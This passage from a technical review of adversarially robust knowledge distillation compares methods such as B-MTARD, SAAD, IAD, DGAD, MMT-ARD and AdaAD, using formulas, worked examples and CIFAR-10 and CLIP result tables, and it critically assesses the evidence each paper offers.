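The shift also affects a student that has learned something. If it had learned the same share from each teacher, measured against their current knowledge scales, the target would still be 0.36. Dividing by each teacher's current knowledge scale would remove this bias with little extra computation, because the teachers' entropies are already available. The bias may help if robustness needs extra weight, but setting that weight explicitly would be easier to understand and adjust.

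### How much does each control add?

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of each control separately with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The table shows the gain in weighted robust accuracy, in percentage points, over a baseline with two teachers, both weights fixed at 0.5, and unadjusted temperatures. The figures for temperature balancing alone and for both controls together are calculated from the differences they report.

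| Controls used | PGD | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss balancing | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Temperature balancing | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| Both | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.54 |

Loss balancing helps on its own, but it adds only 0.33, 0.23 and 0.15 points when the temperatures are already balanced. Temperature balancing adds 0.89, 0.82 and 0.94 points on top of loss balancing, and alone it gives between 81% and 90% of the combined gain.

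This overlap makes sense if much of the original imbalance came from the clean teacher's confidence. Loss balancing can partly compensate by changing the weights, while temperature balancing directly reduces the clean loss and its gradient. When the two losses are already similar in scale, there is less imbalance for the weights to correct.

The result does not prove that matching the entropies caused the gain. Temperature balancing also makes the clean teacher's labels much softer, and soft labels can help a student by themselves. Training with the clean teacher's temperature fixed at its average from a B-MTARD run would show whether the continual adjustment matters. Softening both teachers' labels equally would help separate the effect of soft labels from the effect of balance.

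The smaller gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so for a student with MTARD's clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, the choice of images alone gives weighted robust accuracy a standard error of about 0.35 points. Some of this error cancels when two students are tested on the same images, but results also vary when a student is retrained with different random numbers. Zhao and colleagues report results from the best checkpoints, with no repeated runs or error bars. The gains of 0.15 to 0.33 points from adding loss balancing are therefore weak evidence that it helps. Seeing gains under all three attacks adds little evidence, because the three results come from the same pair of students and share their clean accuracies.

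The combined gain of 1.38 to 1.76 points is more convincing, though repeated runs would still help confirm it. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show which skill improved.

The training curves offer some support for loss balancing. When Zhao and colleagues made the weights adjustable in the MTARD experiments, the relative clean loss finished lower, and what is presumably the adversarial loss reached about the same level as before. (The paper uses the clean loss symbol for both.) If one loss can improve without worsening the other, equal weights were not the best choice for that student.

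Zhao and colleagues also observed that the total training loss fluctuated less with adjustable weights. That comparison is less informative because the total is a weighted sum, so changing the weights changes the total even if neither loss changes. The gradual weight updates may also affect how smooth the curve looks.

### Weighting by recent learning speed

Training can also give more weight to a loss that has been falling slowly, whatever its level. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. The paper's method, ER-APT, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains only prompts, a small set of extra values that accompany the image and text inputs.

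ER-APT does not use a separate teacher. Its clean loss is the cross-entropy with the correct label, and its adversarial loss is the KL divergence between the model's own outputs on the clean and attacked images. For each loss, Jia and colleagues compare the current epoch with the previous one:

v = loss in this epoch / loss in the previous epoch

They call this ratio the learning speed, although a lower value means faster learning. A softmax then turns the two ratios into weights:

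clean weight = 1.0 × 2 × exp(v_c/τ) / [exp(v_c/τ) + exp(v_a/τ)]

adversarial weight = 1.5 × 2 × exp(v_a/τ) / [exp(v_c/τ) + exp(v_a/τ)]

The constants 1.0 and 1.5 are the initial weights, taken from FAP, an earlier method for robust prompts. The factor of 2 preserves these weights when both losses fall by the same proportion. Jia and colleagues set τ, a temperature for the weights, to 1. They keep the initial weights for the first two epochs of training, which lasts only five or ten epochs depending on the experiment.

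Suppose the clean loss falls by 20% in an epoch and the adversarial loss by 5%. The ratios are 0.80 and 0.95, which give a clean weight of 0.93 and an adversarial weight of 1.61. Even if the clean loss halved and the adversarial loss didn't change, the weights would change only to 0.76 and 1.87. The adjustments are mild because the ratios usually stay fairly close to 1.

Unlike MTARD's formula, ER-APT's ignores how far each loss has fallen since the start of training. If the clean loss levels off at 0.2 of its starting value and the adversarial loss at 0.6, MTARD gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75. ER-APT returns to its initial weights, because the ratio of each loss to its value in the previous epoch is 1. It therefore doesn't keep adding weight to a loss that has reached its limit, but it also can't correct a lasting imbalance. Because it compares neighbouring epochs, an unusual first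 batch or an outdated starting loss can't distort the comparison.

The main experiments do not isolate the effect of the weighting, because ER-APT also uses a stronger attack. The attack keeps nine altered versions of each image, selects the most damaging third, and produces new versions by adding random changes and mixing pairs. With 16 training images per class, ER-APT beat FAP across 11 datasets by an average of 1.28 points on clean images and 1.61 points under 100-step PGD. The attack bound was 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

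Jia and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn and tested on both familiar and new classes. Almost every measure got worse without the adjustable weights, but performance dropped especially severely without the new attack.

Tests of the temperature τ also suggest that the weighting has a modest effect. A higher τ makes the adjustments smaller, and at a very high τ the weights would stay at 1.0 and 1.5. The table averages the published results for three datasets of pets, everyday objects and textures. Each result is an average of three runs.

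| Temperature τ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.67% | 47.64% |
| 1 | 77.53% | 48.69% |
| 2 | 77.29% | 48.67% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly halves the adjustments, but average accuracy under attack hardly changes. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the adjustments and reduces average accuracy both on clean examples and under attack, mostly because of the textures dataset, where clean accuracy falls by 2.76 points. On these datasets, adjusting too strongly to differences in learning speed did more harm than adjusting too weakly.

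## Why can a more robust teacher make the student worse?

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student from six robust teachers of increasing size. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the teachers grew from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers and ten times the basic width), then fell with two larger and more robust teachers. The researchers called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that a very large teacher becomes too complex for a small student to learn from.

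Their experiment does not isolate the effect of teacher size. They trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The two largest came from another research group, which had trained them differently.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with B-MTARD's two teachers. When they changed the clean teacher from a ResNet-56 (93.18% accuracy) to a WideResNet (95.83%), the student's weighted robust accuracy under PGD fell from 69.94% to 69.09%. Also replacing the robust teacher with a larger, more robust WideResNet lowered it to 68.49%. The three students ranked in the same order under two other attacks. The paper gives only the averages for this comparison, so either clean or robust accuracy could have fallen, and drops of less than a point between single runs may partly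 be chance.

### Teachers of the same size give different results

Lee and Chung tested the capacity explanation with 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and six distillation methods. The student was always a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows RSLAD results for four of the teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The Chen teacher is unrelated to GradNorm. Overfitting is the drop in the student's test accuracy under PGD, in percentage points, from its best epoch to its last.

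| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |

The most robust teacher produced a student eight points worse than the least robust one did. Teacher size does not explain this order, because the Gowal teacher is the smallest of the four and had the worst student. The full collection includes four WideResNet-28-10 teachers, each with 36 million weights, whose students averaged between 41.81% and 48.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. One teacher was a ResNet-18, the same size as its students. It scored 55.54% under AutoAttack, but its students averaged 45.37%, less than the 46.46% that a ResNet-18 reached with TRADES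 and no teacher.

Students of the Gowal teacher are worse than those of other teachers, but hardly worse than students trained on ordinary hard labels without a teacher. With ARD, the Gowal teacher's student scored 84.39% on clean images and 40.79% under AutoAttack, while plain adversarial training gave 84.27% and 40.85%. The gap between the Gowal teacher's students and those of other teachers was all in robustness. With RSLAD, the Gowal teacher's student had 83.83% clean accuracy, close to the 84.12% of a student taught by a larger version of the Chen teacher, but scored ten points lower under AutoAttack.

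### Transferable examples

Lee and Chung looked for the difference in how teachers respond to attacks made against the student. Let x′ be an adversarial example made against the student, and x″ one made from the same image against the teacher. They call x′ transferable if

KL(T(x′) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x′) ‖ T(x″))

The teacher's output on an adversarial example made against the student is at least as close to its output on one made against the teacher as it is to its output on the clean example.

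Suppose a teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on a clean photograph of a cat, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on an adversarial version made to attack the teacher. If an adversarial example made to attack the student changes the teacher's output to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence of this output is 0.32 from the clean output and 0.09 from the attacked output. The example is transferable because the output is closer to the attacked one. If the teacher's output is instead 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the divergences are 0.004 and 0.39, and the example is not transferable.

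The teacher is right in both cases, so a transferable example need not fool it. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers classified about 99% of the student's adversarial training examples correctly. The cases differ in how much the attack lowers the teacher's confidence.

Transferable examples made up 0.981 of the training data for the Chen teacher, 0.677 for Rebuffi, 0.199 for Bartoldson and 0.149 for Gowal. Across all 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of 0.94 with the students' average accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack has a correlation of −0.33, which is too weak to mean much with 15 teachers. (Both correlations are calculated from the published results.)

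Lee and Chung call the lack of transferable examples the primary cause of failure, but the student's failure could also be why few examples transfer. The share of transferable examples depends on the student as well as the teacher, and attacks on a more robust student may transfer better. When Lee and Chung changed the training method but kept the Bartoldson teacher, the share rose from 0.199 to 0.326.

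In a more direct test, Lee and Chung trained a student from the Bartoldson teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued training on different sets of them. Continuing with the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 and 44.42% for the full set. Continuing with about a tenth of the images was therefore almost as good for robustness as continuing with all of them, although clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%. The full set was still slightly better, so the other images were not simply harmful.

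### Confident labels and adversarial variance

The teachers with poor students gave low-entropy outputs on the student's adversarial examples, close to hard labels. Lee and Chung connect this confidence to robust overfitting through adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on the particular images it was trained on. They split the average loss on attacked test images into three parts:

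average loss = label noise + bias + variance

Label noise is the uncertainty in the correct labels themselves. Bias is the mismatch between the label and a typical student's prediction, and variance is the spread of individual students around that typical prediction:

variance = average of KL(q̄ ‖ q)

Here q is one student's output under attack, and q̄ is the geometric mean of all the students' outputs, rescaled to add up to 1.

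Suppose there are two classes, and two students assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct class. The geometric mean is 0.4 for each class, or 0.5 after rescaling so that the two sum to 1, and the variance is −ln(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.22. If the students instead assign 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.02.

Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting CIFAR-10 into random halves, training a student on each, and repeating this with a new split. The variance was 0.006 for the Chen teacher, 0.027 for Rebuffi, 0.083 for Bartoldson and 0.306 for Gowal, and overfitting increased in the same order. Splitting the data into more parts raised every estimate, because each student had fewer images, but did not change the order of the teachers.

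These four teachers differ in many ways, so a label-mixing experiment is better evidence that confidence matters. Lee and Chung took the Rebuffi teacher, whose students hardly overfit, and mixed its outputs with the hard labels:

mixed label = (1 − λ) × teacher's output + λ × hard label

Variance rose steadily with λ, and students with higher variance overfitted more. The teacher was the same throughout, so its architecture and training cannot explain the change. However, mixing in the hard label also removes information about similar classes, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of confidence.

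### Giving uncertain labels more weight

Lee and Chung's correction, SAAD, multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example, H(T(x′)). In the cat illustration, the entropy is 0.61 for the transferable example and 0.15 for the other, so the first gets about four times the weight. Many methods already run the teacher on x′, so the weights take almost no extra computation. Some other methods, which the next section covers, instead give a teacher's output more weight when the teacher is confident.

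Entropy is a substitute for the definition of a transferable example, which would require a separate attack on the teacher. Lee and Chung motivate it with a lower bound:

KL(T(x′) ‖ T(x)) − KL(T(x′) ‖ T(x″)) ≥ H(T(x′)) + ln m

where m is the smallest probability in T(x″). They acknowledge that the bound is of little use when m is tiny. In fact, its right-hand side can never be positive. With C classes, m is at most 1/C, so ln m is at most −ln C, while the entropy is at most ln C. The bound therefore cannot show that any particular example is transferable with room to spare, and the case for entropy is empirical. With the Gowal teacher, a randomly chosen transferable example had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

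SAAD builds on IGDM, an earlier method that also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes when the image changes. A variant, SAAD-C, adds a separate clean loss with the opposite weighting:

clean term = β × [1 − H(T(x′))/ln C] × KL(T(x) ‖ S(x))

This gives most clean training to images on which the teacher stays confident under attack. The table shows results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

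| Method | Bartoldson, clean | Bartoldson, AutoAttack | Gowal, clean | Gowal, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 84.28% | 44.42% | 83.83% | 40.57% |
| IGDM | 84.75% | 44.94% | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | 85.54% | 50.14% | 86.39% | 49.72% |

Part of the gain comes from weight averaging, a standard technique that averages the student's parameters over the later epochs. In the table, SAAD and SAAD-C use it, but RSLAD and IGDM do not. When Lee and Chung added it to IGDM with the Gowal teacher, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 48.18%, cutting SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2.

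The clean term helps only while it is small. With the Gowal teacher, raising β from 0 to 0.2 increased clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points. Raising it to 0.3 increased clean accuracy by only another 1.7 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by another 7.1. A clean term with equal weight on every image gave a worse trade-off.

Choosing a suitable teacher still worked better than correcting for an unsuitable one. Students trained with the Chen teacher scored 52.21% under AutoAttack with RSLAD and 53.45% with IGDM, both higher than SAAD's score with the much more robust Bartoldson teacher. With a larger version of the Chen teacher, SAAD and IGDM were nearly equal, at 52.69% and 52.55%.

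SAAD's weights also don't reflect why a teacher is confident. They reduce the influence of easy images that the student could learn robustly as much as hard images that it would have to memorise. This may be why adding the weights to ARD lowered clean accuracy from 84.39% to 81.95%.

### Images that students consistently fail to learn

In a second paper, Lee and Chung argue that the shortage of transferable examples is a symptom of a teacher's confidence on a group of training images called the robustly unlearnable set.

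To find this set for a given architecture, they trained ten models with different random seeds for each of six methods, 60 models in total. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers above. They took each model at the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked every CIFAR-10 training image with ten steps of PGD. The unlearnable set contains the images that all 60 models misclassified, the learnable set contains those that all 60 got right, and many images belong to neither.

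The last two columns of the table count the unlearnable images for two of the methods separately.

| Architecture | Learnable, all methods | Unlearnable, all methods | Unlearnable, plain adversarial training | Unlearnable, Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 19,385 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 21,899 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 19,610 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
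| WideResNet-34-10 | 16,397 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The unlearnable set shrinks as networks get larger. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks cannot represent some of the robust features that larger ones use. But the size of the set also depends heavily on the labels. With the Chen teacher, even the largest network failed on almost 10,000 images, probably because the teacher was uncertain about many of them. The learnable set also doesn't grow steadily with network size.

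"Unlearnable" is also too strong a word, because a ResNet-18 trained long enough with hard labels can classify nearly all these images correctly under attack. It has not done so by its best epoch. A larger network may have fewer failures at that point because it uses better features or because it memorises faster, and counts of training images can't distinguish between these explanations.

Liu and colleagues' finding that difficulty rankings barely depend on architecture can be consistent with these results, because a ranking does not determine how many images a network can learn. The order of difficulty could be the same for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 even though the larger network learns more of the images. If the rankings were identical, the larger network's 1,559 failures would probably all be among the smaller one's 5,217. This remains untested, because Lee and Chung report the sizes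 of the sets but not how much they overlap between architectures. Small differences in ranking could matter near the cut-off, because Liu and colleagues' average difference of 0.03 is equivalent to 1,500 places among 50,000 images.

### A model with two features

Lee and Chung extend Li and Li's model of adversarial training to show how these images could harm a student. In the original model, one patch of each input contains a signal and the rest contain noise. In the extended model, the signal uses one of two patterns, u or v. Most training inputs have u, and a few have v.

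The student can learn u but not v, because Lee and Chung force its weights to ignore v throughout training. Both teachers are robust and confident on inputs with u. They differ only on inputs with v:

- The "good" teacher doesn't use v, so it gives both classes a probability of one half.
- The "bad" teacher uses v and is almost certain of the correct class.

The bad teacher is the better classifier. It is bad only for this student.

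The gradient of the loss shows why the difference matters. If p is the teacher's probability for the correct class and q the student's probability for it under attack, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's margin is

q − p

A negative gradient pushes the margin up. On inputs with u, p is close to 1 for both teachers. As the student learns u, q also approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks toward zero.

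On inputs with v, the student cannot detect the signal, so q starts near 0.5. With the good teacher, p is also 0.5, so the gradient starts near zero. If noise raises the student's margin, q exceeds p and the gradient pushes the margin back down. With the bad teacher, the derivative is about −0.5 and stays there until the student becomes more confident, which it can do only by memorising the noise in each input.

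Lee and Chung prove that the bad teacher's gradient is almost identical to that of a hard label. This matches the results on real networks above, where ARD with the Gowal teacher gave nearly the same accuracies as plain adversarial training.

### How memorised noise makes new inputs fragile

Even if the student has also learned u, each pattern it memorises gives the attacker a new way to change the student's answer on other inputs, including those whose signal it has learned.

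Suppose one of the student's filters has memorised a noise pattern and gives it a response of 1. The noise values have standard deviation σ, and the attacker may change each value by ε. By moving every value in the direction that the filter is most sensitive to, the attacker can produce a response of about 0.8ε/σ. If ε is ten times σ, the response is 8. The student's activation function cubes it to 512, while the learned signal contributes something closer to 1. The attacker can therefore reverse the answer without removing the signal. (The numbers are only an illustration, but the theorem does require ε to be much larger than σ.)

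Lee and Chung's theorems give the robust error on new inputs that contain u, with high probability:

| Training | Inputs with v | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | None | Close to 0 |
| Hard labels | A few | At least about one half |
| Good teacher | A few | Close to 0 |
| Bad teacher | A few | At least about one half |

The student learns u in all four cases, and memorisation comes later, as is usual in robust overfitting. The guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited training time, but that time is longer than the student takes to memorise with hard labels or the bad teacher.

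The result also suggests a risk in methods like MTARD, which give the adversarial loss more weight when such images keep that loss high. If the teacher is confident about those images, the extra weight could speed up memorisation.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The most important assumption is that the student can't represent v at all. Lee and Chung build this limit into the student, so the theorem shows what would follow from it but not that real students have it. Some of their own results are hard to explain this way. They trained a ResNet-18, then used it as the teacher for a new ResNet-18. Using the teacher from its best epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while using it from its last epoch increased the overfitting. Both teachers had the same architecture as the student, so neither should have been able to represent features that the student could not.

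The last-epoch teacher was probably confident because it had memorised the hard images. In the model, the bad teacher is confident for a better reason, but the student's gradient depends on the teacher only through its output. A broader explanation therefore seems more plausible, in which confident labels encourage the student to memorise images it has not learned robustly, whether the teacher's confidence comes from better features, more training data or its own memorisation.

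The training attack is also unrealistically weak. As in Li and Li's model, it can change only the signal patch, whereas the attacker at test time can change every patch. This restriction makes failure more likely, because the student is never trained against changes to the noise it memorises. That weakens Lee and Chung's argument that failure in such an idealised setting shows how fundamental the problem is.

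The theorem also assumes sizes very different from CIFAR-10's. Each patch must have more values than the square of the number of training inputs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that square is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 values. The number of inputs with v can grow only logarithmically with patch size, so only a handful can have it, whereas about a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for ResNet-18. Lee and Chung still found the predicted pattern in a simulation with 200 inputs and 100 values per patch, well outside the required range, so the effect may depend less on these extreme sizes than the proof does.

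### Tests on real images

Lee and Chung tested the memorisation account by shuffling the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images and training the network on the full dataset with plain adversarial training. Under attack, the network still predicted the shuffled labels for nearly 100% of those images. Its robust test accuracy followed almost the same course as with the correct labels, so the correct labels had contributed little. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy.

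They also replaced up to 20% of a training set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Overfitting increased with the share of unlearnable images, both in plain adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable. That student's training accuracy under attack levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if it did not fit the unlearnable images.

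Changing the attack bound provides a further check, because a weaker attack leaves fewer images that the student can't learn. The table shows the size of the unlearnable set for ResNet-18 and the robust test accuracy of students distilled from two teachers.

| Attack bound | Unlearnable images | Chen teacher's student | Gowal teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
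| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

At the smallest bound, the unlearnable set and the difference between the teachers both almost disappear. The difference grows to almost 14 points at 8/255 but doesn't increase further at 10/255. A larger bound also changes things other than the unlearnable set, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

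Overfitting of this kind mainly affects robustness. With plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18 classified 10.21% of test images correctly under attack at its best epoch but incorrectly at its last, while 3.30% changed from incorrect to correct. At the last epoch, it still classified over 95% of the images that had become incorrect under attack correctly without an attack.

### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

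The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student can't learn robustly. Training 60 models to find those images would be expensive, so Lee and Chung use a single one:

1. Train one model of the student's architecture with plain adversarial training, and take it at its best epoch.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack.
3. Make adversarial examples from these images against that model.
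4. Measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on the examples, and prefer the teacher with the highest.

Across 19 public teachers for CIFAR-10, this entropy had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy. The teachers' own clean and robust accuracies were poor predictors of it. On the full unlearnable set, the Chen teacher's entropy was 1.91, equivalent to an even choice among almost seven classes, while the Gowal teacher's was 0.20, equivalent to little more than one class.

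Lee and Chung then compared larger versions of these two teachers across five distillation methods. The table shows the averages, with the best-epoch figures calculated from the reported drops.

| Teacher | Entropy | Clean accuracy | PGD, best epoch | PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Chen | 1.882 | 85.10% | 55.50% | 54.97% |
| Larger Gowal | 0.059 | 84.33% | 49.69% | 42.46% |

Stopping at the best epoch would reduce the difference in robust accuracy from 12.5 points to 5.8, so it would avoid much, but not all, of the harm from an unsuitable teacher.

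High entropy is useful only in a teacher that is already good. A network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy but teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung avoid this by considering only teachers that are more robust than the student could become without a teacher. Raising a confident teacher's temperature would also increase its entropy, but it would do so even on learnable images, where the theory requires the teacher to be confident.

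## How should teaching adapt to examples made to fool the student?

Even a well-chosen teacher has to label images unlike those it was trained on, because the attack keeps altering them to fool the student. The teacher is wrong on some of these images, and on others it is right but so confident that the student can match it only by memorising. Researchers have tried relying less on doubtful teacher outputs, choosing different examples for the teacher to label, and updating the teacher.

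### Relying less on an unreliable teacher

In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) tracked a robust teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made to fool the student. The teacher's accuracy fell as distillation went on, even though the teacher did not change. They attribute this to the student becoming more robust, which forces the attack to find harder examples, more of which also fool the teacher.

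Their method, IAD, starts from three cases:

- If the teacher classifies both the clean image and its adversarial version correctly, the student should follow the teacher.
- If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student should also use its own output on the clean image as a target.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should use only its own output.

In a fourth case, the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the adversarial one. This is possible because the attack targets the student and may correct the teacher's answer by chance. Zhu and colleagues rule this case out on the grounds that an attack can only make a wrong answer worse, which would be true of an attack on the teacher.

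In practice, IAD replaces the three cases with a continuous score:

α = (teacher's probability for the correct class on x′)^β

The version built on ARD then minimises

KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − α) × KL(S(x) ‖ S(x′))

The second term pulls the student's output on the adversarial example towards its own output on the clean image. With β = 0.1, the term's weight stays small, at 0.07 if the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and 0.37 if it gives only 0.01. Zhu and colleagues leave the term out for the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, when the student's outputs are still poor.

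This version of IAD adds a self-consistency term to ARD but keeps the first term, the teacher's, at full weight however unreliable the teacher is. That term uses the teacher's output on the clean image, so the teacher's mistakes on adversarial examples never enter the student's target.

For a ResNet-18 student with an adversarially trained teacher, IAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from ARD's 48.05% to 48.66% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.13% to 82.09%. The ablations suggest that the gain has little to do with detecting unreliable outputs:

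| Weight on the teacher's term | Weight on self-consistency | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − α (IAD) | 82.09% | 52.14% |
| α | 1 − α | 83.33% | 51.77% |
| 1 | 1 for every image | 80.04% | 54.14% |
| 1 | 4 for every image | 77.34% | 55.78% |

Reducing the teacher's weight on doubtful examples slightly lowered robustness, and Zhu and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. A constant self-consistency weight, which ignores the teacher's reliability, gave higher accuracy under PGD but considerably lower clean accuracy. The gain under PGD may be partly illusory, because between the first and last rows accuracy rose by 3.6 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class and its closest rival.

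IAD's advantage over ARD has also been hard to reproduce. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10 with two teachers and two students. Under AutoAttack, IAD's results ranged from 0.61 points below ARD's to 0.09 above.

### Sorting images by the teacher's errors

Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, use the teacher's errors to decide which images to attack. Their method, DGAD, builds on AdaAD, whose attack searches for the altered image on which student and teacher disagree most. DGAD adds three parts:

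1. Images that the teacher misclassifies without an attack go into clean distillation only. All other images go into adversarial distillation only.
2. Where the teacher is wrong, DGAD swaps its probabilities for the predicted class and the correct one. If the teacher gives a cat 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the target becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. A penalty on the distance between the student's clean and adversarial outputs applies to every image, so that the two groups don't pull the student in different directions.

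The sorting hardly changes during training, despite the word "dynamic". The teacher is fixed, so an image can change groups only when random cropping or flipping changes the teacher's prediction.

Park and Min tested the parts with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (AdaAD) | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| Sorting | 86.92% | 50.82% |
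| Sorting, labels corrected on adversarial examples | 87.28% | 50.80% |
| Sorting, labels corrected on clean images | 87.81% | 50.26% |
| Sorting, labels corrected on both | 87.53% | 50.33% |
| All three parts | 87.58% | 50.63% |

Sorting alone gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Correcting the teacher's labels on adversarial examples did not change that accuracy, which suggests that wrong labels on those examples were not limiting the student's robustness. Correcting the labels on clean images raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered robustness by about half a point.

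Sorting may help simply because the images that a large robust teacher gets wrong are usually hard ones. Lee and colleagues had already found that removing the hardest images from adversarial training improves robustness. Removing an equal number of hard images that the teacher classifies correctly would show whether its errors matter apart from the images' difficulty, but Park and Min did not test this.

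The complete method's gains over AdaAD vary widely. With a larger teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.66% to 51.10% and clean accuracy from 83.79% to 85.30%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 17.41% to 17.18%.

### Weighting two teachers by confidence

With a clean and a robust teacher, doubt about one can shift weight to the other. B-MTARD adjusts this balance for the whole training set, while Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, adjust it for each image. Their students are versions of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. For each image, they divide the robust teacher's highest class probability by the clean teacher's. Calling this ratio ρ, they set

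robust teacher's weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(ρ − c)))

and give the clean teacher the rest. The slope λ controls how sharply the weight responds, and the offset c sets the ratio at which the teachers count equally. With λ = 5 and c = 0.5, for example, a robust teacher with a highest probability of 0.6 against the clean teacher's 0.9 gets a weight of 0.70. If its highest probability is only 0.3, its weight is 0.30.

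Unlike IAD's score, this rule doesn't use the correct label, so it gives a teacher that is confidently wrong as much weight as one that is confidently right.

The abstract reports a 4.32-point gain in robust accuracy for a student called ViT-B-32. The text calculates this from a baseline of 45.02%, but the paper's own results table gives the baseline as 49.00%, which leaves a gain of 0.34 points:

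| Attack bound | One robust teacher | MMT-ARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.84% | 63.48% |
| 1/255 | 49.00% | 49.34% |
| 2/255 | 34.56% | 34.78% |
| 3/255 | 22.72% | 22.24% |
| 4/255 | 13.76% | 12.92% |

For this student, the method mainly improves clean accuracy, and it lowers robustness at the two larger bounds. A ResNet-101 student gained much more, from 20.44% to 27.30% at 1/255, but its baseline was far weaker.

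A tuned fixed weight does about as well as the confidence rule. With the two losses weighted six to one in favour of the robust teacher, ViT-B-32 reached 63.88% accuracy on clean images and 34.42% on adversarial images with perturbations bounded by 2/255, compared with 63.48% and 34.78% for confidence weighting. Equal weights gave 72.14% and 11.54%. The average weight matters a great deal, but adjusting it for each image seems to add little. The confidence rule also needs tuning, since λ and c have to be chosen.

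### Involving the teacher in the attack

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, question using a single target for every altered version of an image. A robust teacher's output varies within the attack bound. If the student has to match the teacher's output for the clean image everywhere in that region, it becomes smoother than the teacher. Huang and colleagues blame this extra smoothness for part of the loss in clean accuracy.

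Ideally, the student would match the teacher at every point within the bound. Averaging the mismatch over all those points is impractical, so their method, AdaAD, finds the largest mismatch and reduces that. The largest value can never be below the average, so pushing it down also limits the average:

attack: find the x′ that maximises KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′))

training: minimise KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) on that x′

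Take an image with two possible classes, to which the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 without an attack. The attack can choose between two altered versions:

| Version | Teacher's probability for the correct class | Student's probability | Mismatch with teacher's clean output | Mismatch with teacher's output on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
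| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

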